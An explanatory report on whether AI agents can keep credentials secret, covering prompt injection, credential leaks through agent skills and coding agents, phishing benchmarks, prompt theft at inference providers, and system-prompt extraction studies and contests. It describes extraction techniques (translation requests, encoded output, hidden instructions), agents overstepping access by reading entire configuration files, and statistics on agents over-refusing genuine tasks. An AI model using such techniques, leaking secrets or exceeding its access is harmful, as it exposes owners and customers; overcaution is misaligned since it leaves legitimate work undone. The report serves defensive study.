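# Can a language model be trusted to hold credentials it must not reveal?

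## What does it mean to trust a model with a credential?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, carrying out the actions the model selects, such as reading a mailbox, looking up an order or paying a supplier. Many of those actions need a credential, a string such as a password, an API key or an access token that gives its holder access to a service. (An API lets one program use another, and an API key is roughly a password for programs.) Agents also read text from strangers in emails, web pages and shared documents, often in the same session in which they hold the credential. Whether the credential stays secret depends partly on how the model behaves and partly on how engineers design the software around it.

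The owner of a small online shop might use an assistant to read the owner's email, answer customers, and issue refunds. To issue refunds, the assistant holds a key to the shop's account at a payment service. Anyone who knows the shop's email address can send the assistant text.

### The context window and the agent loop

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from the text in its context window. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. Earlier messages stay in the window in full unless the software trims or summarises them, and the window holds up to a million tokens for Anthropic's larger models. The operator (the business or developer deploying the model) puts instructions, called the system prompt,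 near the top of the window before anything the user writes, and some operators include keys in it.

The model cannot act by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how the model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, and other software runs it. That software, the harness, also builds the context window and returns the results to the model.

In the shop, a session might start with the owner asking the assistant to deal with the refund requests that came in overnight. The harness sends the model the system prompt, a description of the available tools (read email, send email, create refund) and the owner's message. The model replies with a tool call to read email. The harness fetches the emails, appends their text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then requests a $40 refund on one order, and the harness passes the request to the payment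 service and appends the result. The loop continues until the model replies with a final answer instead of a tool call.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the software flattens the conversation into a single string on every pass. If the operator wrote the payment key into the system prompt, the key is in the same string as a stranger's email.

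### Prompt injection

Model developers do label each message in that string with its author, and they train models to heed the labels. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority, and the model should use this ranking to settle conflicts between them. But no separate program enforces the ranking, so it depends on how reliably the model has learned to follow it.

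In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that the model obeys as an instruction. The attacker may be the user, typing into the chat (direct injection), or may plant the text somewhere the agent will read it later (indirect injection). Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated indirect injection against Bing's chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and argued that such applications blur the line between data and instructions. The attacker can also hide the instruction from people. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, gives the example of Unicode characters that software processes but does not display. The shop's owner could open an email, see a mild complaint about a late parcel, and miss a hidden instruction for the assistant to forward its payment key.

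Models have become much harder to fool in this way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures from Anthropic's own system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a model. Injection failed against Claude Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. It is hard to know how those rates apply to a real inbox, where attackers choose the scenario and can keep sending messages. A 2 percent success rate is also more serious for a key than for a botched summary, because a thief needs to succeed only once.

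### What is special about a credential

Most secrets are facts about someone. A credential is a working part, and three of its properties matter for what follows.

Anyone who copies a credential can use it. One common type is the bearer token, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for it, defines as a token that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving anything further. The program sends the token in a header, a line at the start of its request, and the service grants access. What a thief can do with a stolen key depends on its permissions. *API keys*, the payment company Stripe's guide for developers, distinguishes a secret key, which has unrestricted permissions, from a restricted key, which allows only what the account's owner chose. Stripe staff have described a developer whose AI coding agent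 put a live secret key into the code of a public web page, where attackers found it and began making calls against the account. An owner can reduce this risk somewhat by limiting a key to the addresses of known servers, so that a copy won't work from elsewhere.

A credential can also be replaced, unlike a diagnosis or a date of birth. An account's owner can rotate a Stripe key, either killing the old one immediately or letting both work for up to seven days while the software switches over. Jones and Hardt go further and recommend issuing tokens that expire within an hour. But a leak that nobody notices can do more harm than an obvious one, because the owner has no reason to rotate the key. Stripe's *Best practices for managing secret API keys* warns that the company does not guarantee it will detect every leaked key.

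The third property is that a credential's exact value matters only when a request goes out. To decide on a refund, the assistant needs to know the order, the amount, the shop's policy and perhaps that it has permission to issue refunds, but not the characters of the key. Hiding the key therefore doesn't make the assistant worse at its job, provided something else can insert the key when the request is sent. In this respect, credentials are easier to keep secret than information the assistant needs for its decisions. An assistant that books medical appointments, for example, has to know the patient's complaint to choose a clinic.

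### Three things one might demand

"Keeping a secret" can mean several things, and people who disagree about whether models can do it are sometimes asking for different ones.

The weakest requirement is that the model does not state the secret, even when someone asks for it. Current models do this well in simple tests. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a number to protect and asked for it outright 160 times, and the models refused every time.

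A stronger requirement is that nobody can make the model send the secret anywhere, whatever input they try and whatever route they use, including a tool call, a web address containing the key, or a reply that encodes it. Refusing direct requests does not show that a model meets this requirement. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues used prompt injection to make a personal agent encode its owner's nine-digit US Social Security number in a prearranged feature of its output. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered the whole number in roughly three out of four trials, although asking for it directly never worked.

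The strongest requirement is that nothing the model outputs depends on the secret, a property computer scientists call noninterference. If the shop swapped its key for a different one with the same permissions, no outsider could tell from the assistant's behaviour. The request to the payment service must carry the real key, so the requirement applies only to what reaches anyone else. A model that meets it cannot be tricked into disclosing the key, because its output to others contains no information about the key.

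This last demand is reasonable for a credential, because the key's characters should never affect a decision. It is hard to meet because a model conditions each token on its entire context, so a secret anywhere in the window can shift the probabilities of unrelated words, as Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*. They put a four-digit PIN in a system prompt, asked for lists of random numbers, and found a statistical trace of the PIN in the lists even after discarding any list that contained the PIN or a near copy.

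### Four adversaries

How much of this matters depends on who is trying to get the key.

When the shop's owner is the only user, the user is not an adversary, because the key belongs to the owner. But if the same assistant chats with customers on the shop's website, every customer is a user, and the key belongs to someone else. A hostile user can talk to the model directly, see every reply and try again with different wording.

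**Someone who writes text the agent reads** may never see the assistant's replies, so they need a way to get instructions to the agent and a way to get the credential out. Costa and colleagues model this attacker, who can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls, but cannot see what passes between harness and model. The instructions arrive in an email, and the credential might leave in an email to an outside address or through a visit to a web page whose owner can read the visitor statistics. Such people need not be criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how the company, as part of its measures against abuse, sent AI agents prompts seeking local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud has said it will stop.

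**An observer of ordinary outputs**, such as a supplier who exchanges routine emails with the assistant, tries to infer the secret from the replies without injecting anything or asking for anything improper. The attack takes preparation: Fairoze and colleagues had to know the length of the real secret and first train a decoder on the target model's responses to secrets they had chosen. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and at least a close approximation of the prompt. Their result concerns short PINs and leaves alphanumeric credentials to future work, so it does not show that anyone can recover a payment key from routine emails.

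**An adversary who can read the logs or the provider's systems** doesn't need to interact with the model. The harness sends the text of the context window to the company running the model, sometimes through intermediaries, and copies may remain at each stop. The security newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises a test by the security company Dragos. Between July and November, Dragos researchers sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing unique web addresses and bait credentials. Third parties visited the addresses and used credentials for Amazon's cloud. Dragos reported evidence of compromised providers and of marketplace providers reading customers' prompts without authorisation.

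Even the strongest of the three demands is useless against this fourth adversary, because all three concern the model's output and here the key leaks on its way into the model. A stranger could copy the key from a log even if the model refused every request and its output did not depend on the key at all.

### Where the secret sits

Engineers can choose how directly a model handles a key, and much of the key's security depends on that choice rather than on the model's character.

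In the simplest arrangement the key is in the context window, because the operator put it in the system prompt or the owner pasted it into the chat. All four adversaries then have something to aim at. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list where copies can go from there: conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code, error messages. (They work for Corvic AI, and the product they test as a remedy is the company's own.)

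A harness can instead keep the key behind a named variable. Costa and colleagues describe this mechanism for the results of tool calls, and it would work the same way for a key. The harness stores the key in its own memory and shows the model only a name, such as PAYMENT_KEY. When the model uses that name as an argument in a tool call, the harness substitutes the real key just before running the call. Because the model never receives the key, the text it writes cannot reveal it. But the model can still cause the key to be sent to the wrong place. If a malicious email persuades it to send a message whose body is PAYMENT_KEY, the harness may fill in the real key and send it. The harness therefore needs a rule about which tools may receive the key and where they may send it. Costa and colleagues found that without such policy checks, every design they tested, including their own, remained open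 to practical injection attacks.

The third arrangement puts the key completely out of the model's reach. The model names a service and an action, and software called a credential broker holds the key and adds it to the outgoing request. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which covers a standard way of connecting models to tools, describes a simple version in which the key goes into a request header in the client's configuration. The model has neither the key nor a name for the key that it could put in the wrong place.

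An assistant that has never held the key may still be able to use it. Keeping the key secret therefore doesn't stop an email from persuading the assistant to refund a stranger. Stripe addresses this separately by letting owners tag a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent. Under its default rules, sensitive actions with that key, such as refunds and payouts, then wait for a human reviewer.

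A key can also enter a model's context by accident. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 "skills", add-on packages for agents, and attributed 73.5 percent of the vulnerabilities they found to debug logging. Agent frameworks feed whatever a program prints into the context window, so one forgotten print statement can expose a key that was meant to stay out of the model's reach.

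## How do credentials leak from AI agents today?

An agent's key can leak when a script prints it into the context window, when the model types it into the wrong website, or when a thief copies it from the prompt on its way to the model. Researchers published evidence on each route in 2026. Their studies count different things (add-on packages, simulated logins, stolen prompts), so their results can't be combined to show which route leaks the most keys. But they do show fairly clearly who could have prevented each kind of leak.

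### Printed into the context window

Chen and colleagues found the forgotten print statement in their study of agent skills. Each skill contains written instructions for the model and, usually, scripts that do the work. Many agent frameworks run those scripts on the user's computer with the user's access, so a skill for tidying spreadsheets can also read the file where the user keeps cloud passwords.

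In February 2026 the researchers took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a marketplace with 170,226 skills, and randomly sampled a tenth of them (17,022). A search of the text and code for risky credential handling left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and supplied fake credentials with a marker unique to that skill. Each skill ran three times with an ordinary request and three times with content containing a planted instruction, such as an instruction in a web page to output the API key. These tests flagged 1,427 skills, which three of the researchers reviewed by hand. They cleared 907 because those skills openly sent a credential to a service that needed it. The remaining 520, about 3 percent of the sample, had 1,708 issues in total, which the researchers sorted into ten patterns.

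| Cause | Pattern | What happens | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Information exposure | A script prints the credential or returns it in its output | 1,007 |
| Carelessness | Hard-coded credentials | The author leaves a key in the code or documentation | 249 |
| Carelessness | Insecure storage | The key travels in a command line or a web address | 110 |
| Carelessness | Artifact leakage | The key stays behind in temporary files or command history | 5 |
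| Malice | Remote exploitation | The skill lets an attacker run commands | 176 |
| Malice | Defence evasion | The skill disguises its code | 116 |
| Malice | Credential compromise | The skill steals keys or tricks the user into giving them | 28 |
| Malice | Data exfiltration | The skill records and sends out data | 12 |
| Malice | Resource hijacking | The skill mines cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Malice | Persistence | The skill keeps the attacker's access open | 1 |

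Some of the malicious patterns, such as mining cryptocurrency, aren't credential leaks in themselves, so the total of 1,708 slightly overstates the number of leaks. Debug logging accounts for 73.5 percent of the 1,371 issues caused by carelessness, or 59 percent of all the issues.

Programmers print values to check their work. On a developer's own machine, the output appears in a terminal window and usually goes no further. When an agent runs the script, the output goes into the context window, because the model uses it to determine what the script did. One skill for Google Workspace printed its access tokens this way, so anyone who could put text in front of the model could ask for them. Chen and colleagues confirmed in their sandbox that an indirect injection could extract these tokens.

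Of the 437 careless skills, 237 did not leak consistently on ordinary requests but did leak when the researchers planted an instruction. In these cases the skill exposed the secret to the agent, which then revealed it to an outsider. Chen and colleagues recommend that harnesses strip anything that looks like a credential from a script's output before the model receives it. That should work for keys with a recognisable format, but a filter would probably miss many ordinary passwords because they have no particular format.

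Hard-coded keys are a more familiar problem. About 72 percent of the affected skills had signs of AI assistance in their development history, and the researchers suspect that coding tools spread the habit. We can't tell whether they did without knowing how common AI assistance is among skills without hard-coded keys. Once a key has leaked, the owner has to replace it, because deleting it from the code doesn't remove it from other people's copies. After developers had cleaned up their own copies, the same credentials remained in more than 50 others.

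All of this evidence comes from one marketplace, and the 3 percent is a share of the skills listed there. If people mostly install a few popular, well-maintained skills, the typical user's risk is lower than that figure suggests.

### Coding agents that mishandle live secrets

Sometimes the agent finds the secret itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports that a coding assistant could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read through all the variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files and leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. Udinmwen attributes this to agents lacking institutional memory and ignoring past warnings. TechRadar, which published the story, tagged it with the name of a security vendor, NordLayer, so it may rest on the account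 of a company with a commercial interest in the problem.

The Together AI case is better documented because the company disclosed it. Together AI runs other developers' models for paying customers. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had stored samples of customers' prompts from June and July in a private online repository for testing. One of its AI coding agents, while working on a separate public project, included a credential for the private repository in the published code. An outsider found the credential and downloaded the samples, which contained five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted in prompts. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider then tested secrets found in the samples.

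So one leaked credential exposed others. The customers had only sent prompts containing secrets, and someone else's agent made the mistake.

### Typed into the wrong website

An attacker can get a password from an agent without injecting a command, by deceiving it about who is asking. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on phishing, in which a fake page poses as a service where the user has an account. The agents were given made-up passwords and personal details for 15 invented services, including banks, clinics and shops. Eight signs distinguished the fake pages from the real ones, including a misspelled domain, a bare numerical address, a certificate warning, and the correct domain over unencrypted HTTP. Each fake page had a genuine counterpart, so an agent could not score well by refusing everything. The benchmark records a leak only when the agent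 submits the data.

In the directed setting, the user supplies an address and asks the agent to log in there. In the unattended setting, the user asks the agent to sort an inbox and never mentions logging in. In a third setting, the agent encounters a phishing message about a real task, such as paying a bill that is due, and is tested on whether it can finish the task through the service's trusted address without leaking anything.

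| Model | Directed: leaked | Directed: genuine task left undone | Unattended: leaked | Unattended: genuine task left undone | Finished by trusted route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
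| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 8.2% |

Every model leaked credentials in both of the first two settings. Unattended agents leaked less, largely because they completed fewer requests. Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2 percent to 1.8 percent, but it left 88.3 percent of the genuine requests undone.

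The directed figures probably overstate how easily a phisher could steal passwords from these agents. When the page had the right domain but used plain HTTP, every model leaked in more than 80 percent of cases. Sending a password over HTTP is a mistake because anyone along the connection can read it, but the password still goes to the right company. Without the HTTP cases, Sonnet 5's directed leak rate falls to about 10 percent and Opus 4.8's to about 23 percent. The services are also fictional, and in half of the directed scenarios the agent had no record of the official domain, so it had nothing to compare with a page that had the right name but the wrong ending, whereas a model would often know the domain of a real bank.

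The user's tone made a large difference. Ahmed and colleagues phrased the requests in trusting, neutral, hurried and cautious tones. When a cautious user asked GPT-5-mini to check the site first, its directed leak rate was 9.4 percent, compared with 59.9 percent for a neutral request. But it also left 46.9 percent of genuine logins undone, compared with none with the neutral request. It's debatable whether that counts as failure, because the cautious user had told the agent to stop if it wasn't sure, and it often had no way to be sure. Surprisingly, hurried requests led to fewer leaks than neutral ones in six of the seven models. In the unattended setting, cautious requests reduced the five commercial models' leak rates to about 3 percent or less, but the models completed almost none of the genuine tasks.

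Concrete help with checking the destination worked much better than general advice. An instruction to act safely and use good judgement barely changed GPT-5-mini's directed leak rate (71.9 percent without it, 70.3 percent with it), and Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more often with it. When the researchers supplied the official domain and told agents to compare it with the page's, GPT-5-mini's leak rate dropped to 22.4 percent, and the share of genuine logins it failed to complete fell from 25 percent to 1.6 percent. Five of the seven models leaked less and completed more genuine logins. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 still leaked in 12.5 percent of cases when a tool compared the domains for them. One in eight phishing cases used plain HTTP, so these may account for nearly all the remaining leaks. Ahmed and colleagues found that agents match the domain name and ignore the missing encryption.

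A stricter policy, written as a paragraph in the system prompt, had mixed results. It told unattended agents to enter stored data only on an account's exact official domain and listed those domains, but no software enforced it. GPT-5.6-luna's leak rate fell from 43.8 to 12.5 percent, and it completed more of the genuine tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate fell from 16.7 to 6.2 percent, but the share of genuine tasks it left undone rose from 31.2 to 87.5 percent.

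Agents rarely finished the job by the trusted route. GPT-5-mini did best, finishing 27.7 percent of the 672 cases where this was possible. It finished 38.1 percent when its records held the full login address and 17.3 percent when it had to work out the address from an old email. Opus 4.8 never leaked credentials in this setting and never finished the job, but it flagged the message in 722 of 768 cases. Many owners would be happy with that, since a shop owner who is told that a refund notice looks fake loses only a little time.

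### Copied after the prompt has left

A prompt often reaches the model by way of a gateway, a service that forwards it to whichever company will run the model. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports what Dragos learned from the bait it planted in nearly two million prompts. According to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, the Amazon keys among the bait worked but opened only empty accounts. These are canary tokens, secrets whose only purpose is to raise an alarm when someone uses them. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, notes that each secret appeared in exactly one request, so any later use pointed back to the route that had leaked it. (McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software for keeping secrets out of prompts.)

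Attackers had broken into at least three providers. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three providers knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach. During a few short periods in late October, a thief took every request that Dragos sent to one provider, and those requests contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys. The provider had rejected some of the requests before they reached a model, so the thief must have been copying traffic as it arrived. In some cases, the thief took only hours to start testing keys, searching the accounts for more secrets, and trying to add new users to keep access.

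Other people read prompts without breaking in. On one marketplace, where the cheapest seller wins each request, sellers turned on logging and collected the prompts they received. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand. The same person tested several Amazon keys, one of which had come through a gateway that was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. Customers of such a gateway don't know that the marketplace is involved.

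Privacy settings didn't reliably protect prompts. Thieves took some requests sent under Zero Data Retention, a setting under which the provider promises not to routinely store prompts after processing them. Dragos found that a Chinese AI lab, which it does not name, had visited the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no retention or no data collection. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) gives one Chinese developer's explanation for visits of this kind. MiniMax announced on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed, and it reports no sign that prompts or responses otherwise reached third parties. Atlas Cloud, which resells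 MiniMax's models, still advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to those models as exposed.

Some copies did reach people. The Hacker News reports that 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, people in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it on three desktops and three phones.

The gateway OpenRouter responded by dropping three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which connects to a particular model at a particular provider. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that some of the withdrawals were precautionary and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It also links to providers' own incident notices, including Together AI's.

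Three breached providers is a minimum, because canary tokens reveal a theft only when someone uses the stolen token. The study also doesn't estimate how likely theft is with an ordinary prompt, because the researchers chose which routes to test. Dragos considers running the model oneself safest, followed by dealing directly with the company that provides the service, although it also recorded large US providers revisiting links after a request.

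Credentials can leak through a model provider even when it takes unusual care. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that ran models on the company's servers. On 8 November the intruder could have seen requests as one server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys, which the company has since revoked.

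### Who could have prevented these leaks?

The leaks in the phishing tests came from the model's decisions, since a model with perfect judgement would have sent the password only to the right site or to nobody. The harness still made them possible by letting the model submit a password to any address. Ordinary software could compare the domain, check for encryption and refuse to submit the form if either were wrong. It would do this the same way every time, whatever the user's tone.

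The printed tokens are the fault of the harness and the skill's author. A perfect model would refuse to repeat a token to a stranger, but the harness would already have sent it to the provider. A malicious skill can also steal credentials without the model's cooperation. Chen and colleagues found one that advertised weather forecasts while its script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker. The script could read the file because the framework gave it the same access as the user.

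When a coding agent leaks a credential, both the model and the company that deployed it can be at fault. The agent at Together AI chose what to put in the public code, and a better model would have left the credential out. The company had also let an agent with access to a live credential publish code, apparently without a check that caught the credential first.

Better models should reduce the phishing leaks but would not protect secrets that thieves copy in transit or at the provider. Keeping the key out of the prompt, as a credential broker does, protects it from both careless printing and dishonest resellers. This would also have protected Together AI's customers, who controlled their own prompts but not the company's coding agent.

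## Can outsiders extract what a system prompt contains?

If a shop owner puts a payment key in an assistant's system prompt and tells the model to keep it secret, a customer chatting with the assistant has to get the model to disobey, unlike a thief who copies the prompt in transit. Researchers call this system prompt extraction. Most of them have studied whether a rival could copy a company's instructions, which can run to thousands of words. A smaller number of tests and public contests use a short secret, so they are a better guide to whether a key would leak.

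### How researchers measure extraction

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, considered an attacker who can send a chatbot about a hundred messages and see only its replies. They wrote five simple messages asking the model to repeat the text it has received, then used GPT-4 to paraphrase these into 100 more. Running the whole set against one prompt on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

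A model asked for its system prompt can make up plausible instructions instead. An attacker who has never seen the real prompt can spot inventions by comparing replies. Text that stays nearly the same across many differently worded requests is probably real, because inventions tend to vary. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 16,000 extracted texts to make this judgement. Its confident guesses were right more than 90 percent of the time for every target model they report in detail except Alpaca-7B, a small early model, for which they were right 80 percent of the time.

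They scored the guesses in two ways. An exact match contains every sentence of the prompt word for word. An approximate match allows small differences. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. For a prompt *p* and a guess *g*, the guess passes if

LCS(*p*, *g*) / length(*p*) ≥ 0.9

Later studies often use cosine similarity instead. Software turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and two texts with similar meanings score close to 1.

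These measures make sense for instructions but can mislead about credentials. If a 300-token prompt includes a 20-token key, a guess that reproduces everything except the key covers 93 percent of the prompt and passes the approximate test. A reply containing only the key fails, even though it gives an attacker the credential they wanted.

Word overlap can be misleading even for instructions. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A guess that tells the agent to refuse to do any of this scores 84 out of 100 on a common overlap measure, while a guess that gets the task right in different words scores 27.

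Checking whether the exact string appears in the reply is an objective test for a short secret, but it misses some leaks. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) labelled 200 outputs from agent systems and found 88 exact leaks, plus 12 that gave away useful sensitive content in some other form. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) uses a second model as a judge and counts fragments, paraphrases and encoded copies as leaks. Even such a judge would probably miss a secret that leaks through harmless-looking output, such as the lists of numbers that Fairoze and colleagues studied.

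### Results up to 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models on 853 prompts from three sources: instructions written by a language model, opening messages that people had typed into ChatGPT, and a public collection of role descriptions. By the approximate measure, the share of prompts they recovered ranged from 68 percent for Alpaca-7B to 95 percent for Llama-2-chat-70B. They recovered 86 percent from GPT-4, although they used only 15 queries on it to save money. They recovered fewer prompts exactly, between 43 and 74 percent depending on the model.

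Some of these models had special markers separating the system prompt from the user's message, but these didn't stop the leaks. More capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to attack, though the correlation was weak (0.28). This is plausible for models of that period, since a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's.

Other researchers had software write the attacks. In an optimised attack, the attacker tries many variations of a query on a model they can run themselves, keeps the ones that leak most, and sends the result to the real target. It isn't clear that this works better than plain English. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, report that an optimised attack called PLeak recovered 73 percent of prompts exactly from a Llama model, while their own step-by-step instructions in ordinary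 language recovered 87 percent. They took PLeak's figure from an earlier paper, so some of the gap may come from differences between model versions. In a later test, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, found that PLeak's similarity score fell from 0.77 on DeepSeek V3 to 0.45 on the better-defended GPT-4o, while the score for a fixed catalogue of handwritten templates fell from 0.95 to 0.70.

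By 2025, extraction rates without defenses had fallen somewhat. Das and colleagues counted an extraction as successful when its cosine similarity to the real prompt was at least 0.9. GPT-4.1 leaked 29 to 80 percent of prompts, depending on the query and the set of prompts, compared with 46 to 99 percent for GPT-4. Both models are well out of date, so these rates are mostly useful as history.

### Newer models

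In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported a 100 percent success rate against 41 commercial models, which sounds much worse than the older results. Their attacker is an AI agent that gets 20 attempts per model and chooses from 28 techniques, half of them single messages and half longer conversations. It favours techniques that have already worked on the target, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

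The researchers reached the 100 percent figure by counting an extraction as successful if repeated attempts agreed with each other, because nobody outside the company knows the real prompt for most of the models. A model that always describes itself in the same vague terms would pass. Of the extracted prompts, 68 percent contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines, and only one, from Grok, was close to word for word. The method did work where the researchers could check it, producing a version of Grok's prompt with a similarity of 0.89 to the one published by its developer, xAI. But a model can describe its instructions without reciting them, and a thief would need the exact text of a payment key to use it.

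Longer prompts also make extraction harder. Li and colleagues found that a standard attack recovered less as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and even less when the software showed the user only the final answer. They then built a better attack that rebuilds the prompt one section at a time, so this protection may not last.

The most relevant test for credentials is the more recent *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), which gave the same random 16-character code to 363 models available through OpenRouter as of 6 October. The system prompt instructed each model never to reveal the code, even through poetry, translation or games. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sometimes steered by a human researcher, then tried to extract it. A reply counted as a leak only if it contained the whole code, and software hid the code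 from the agent so that the agent couldn't carry it from one conversation to the next.

The agent got the code from 296 models. Another 50 did not reveal it, and 17 were unusable for the test, for instance because they produced only audio. The first technique, asking for a French translation of the instructions, worked on 116 models even though the system prompt had explicitly ruled out translation. A request to rewrite the instructions in simpler English worked on another 67. French may not be the best language for this, because the agent tried it first and dropped each model once it had leaked, so later techniques were tried only on models that had resisted the earlier ones.

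The newest large models from four American developers were among those that held out:

| Developer | Examples that gave up the code | Examples that held out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
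| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7 Max, Qwen3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8 Max |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, V4.1 Flash | none |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.7 Code, Kimi K3 | none |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | none |

After the easier models had leaked, the researcher steered the agent through about 2,700 more conversations, using fictional languages, fake tool results, forged system messages and many other tactics. These produced one more capture. This is decent evidence that the newest models are harder to crack, but the attacker was a single, fairly cheap model, and Serpa and colleagues stress that resisting these attacks doesn't prove a model is secure.

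The test also doesn't measure how often a model leaks, because one success was enough to count. The code it used had no stated purpose, and a model might guard a string more carefully if the system prompt called it a payment key. The researchers leave that question to future work.

Newer models aren't always safer, either. Extraction failed against GPT-5 but succeeded against the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI runs its own extraction test, in which a malicious user tries to get a secret out of the system prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that the fast version of GPT-5 had got worse on the group of tests that includes this one, which check whether models put system instructions first. An operator who upgrades a model would be wise to test it again.

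### Contests to win a secret

For years, people have played games that involve getting secrets out of language models. In Gandalf, run by the security company Lakera, players try to extract a password. A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security, used a variant with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In Tensor Trust, players both attack and defend. The game has produced 563,000 attacks, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Serpa and colleagues note that some Tensor Trust attacks also worked on real applications.

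Researchers now reuse these attacks to test new models, and scores have improved a lot. Llama-3.1-Instruct resisted only 16.7 percent of 570 Tensor Trust attacks aimed at extracting secrets. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, reports that GPT-5-Mini resisted 86 percent of Tensor Trust attacks and 99 percent of Gandalf attacks when the protected instruction was in the system message.

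A score of 99 percent on old attacks is weak evidence of how a model would do against someone who can see it refuse and try something else. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini on 19 kinds of task. In several, the model had to protect a password or PIN, and in others it had to follow rules such as avoiding a banned word. A pool of prize money, usually $510, went to whoever succeeded on a given task. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks, after an average of 33 attempts per task.

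Only 1.5 percent of attempts succeeded. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *q* = 0.015 and *n* = 33, this is 39 percent, close to the observed result. An operator should therefore consider how many attempts an attacker gets as well as how often attempts fail.

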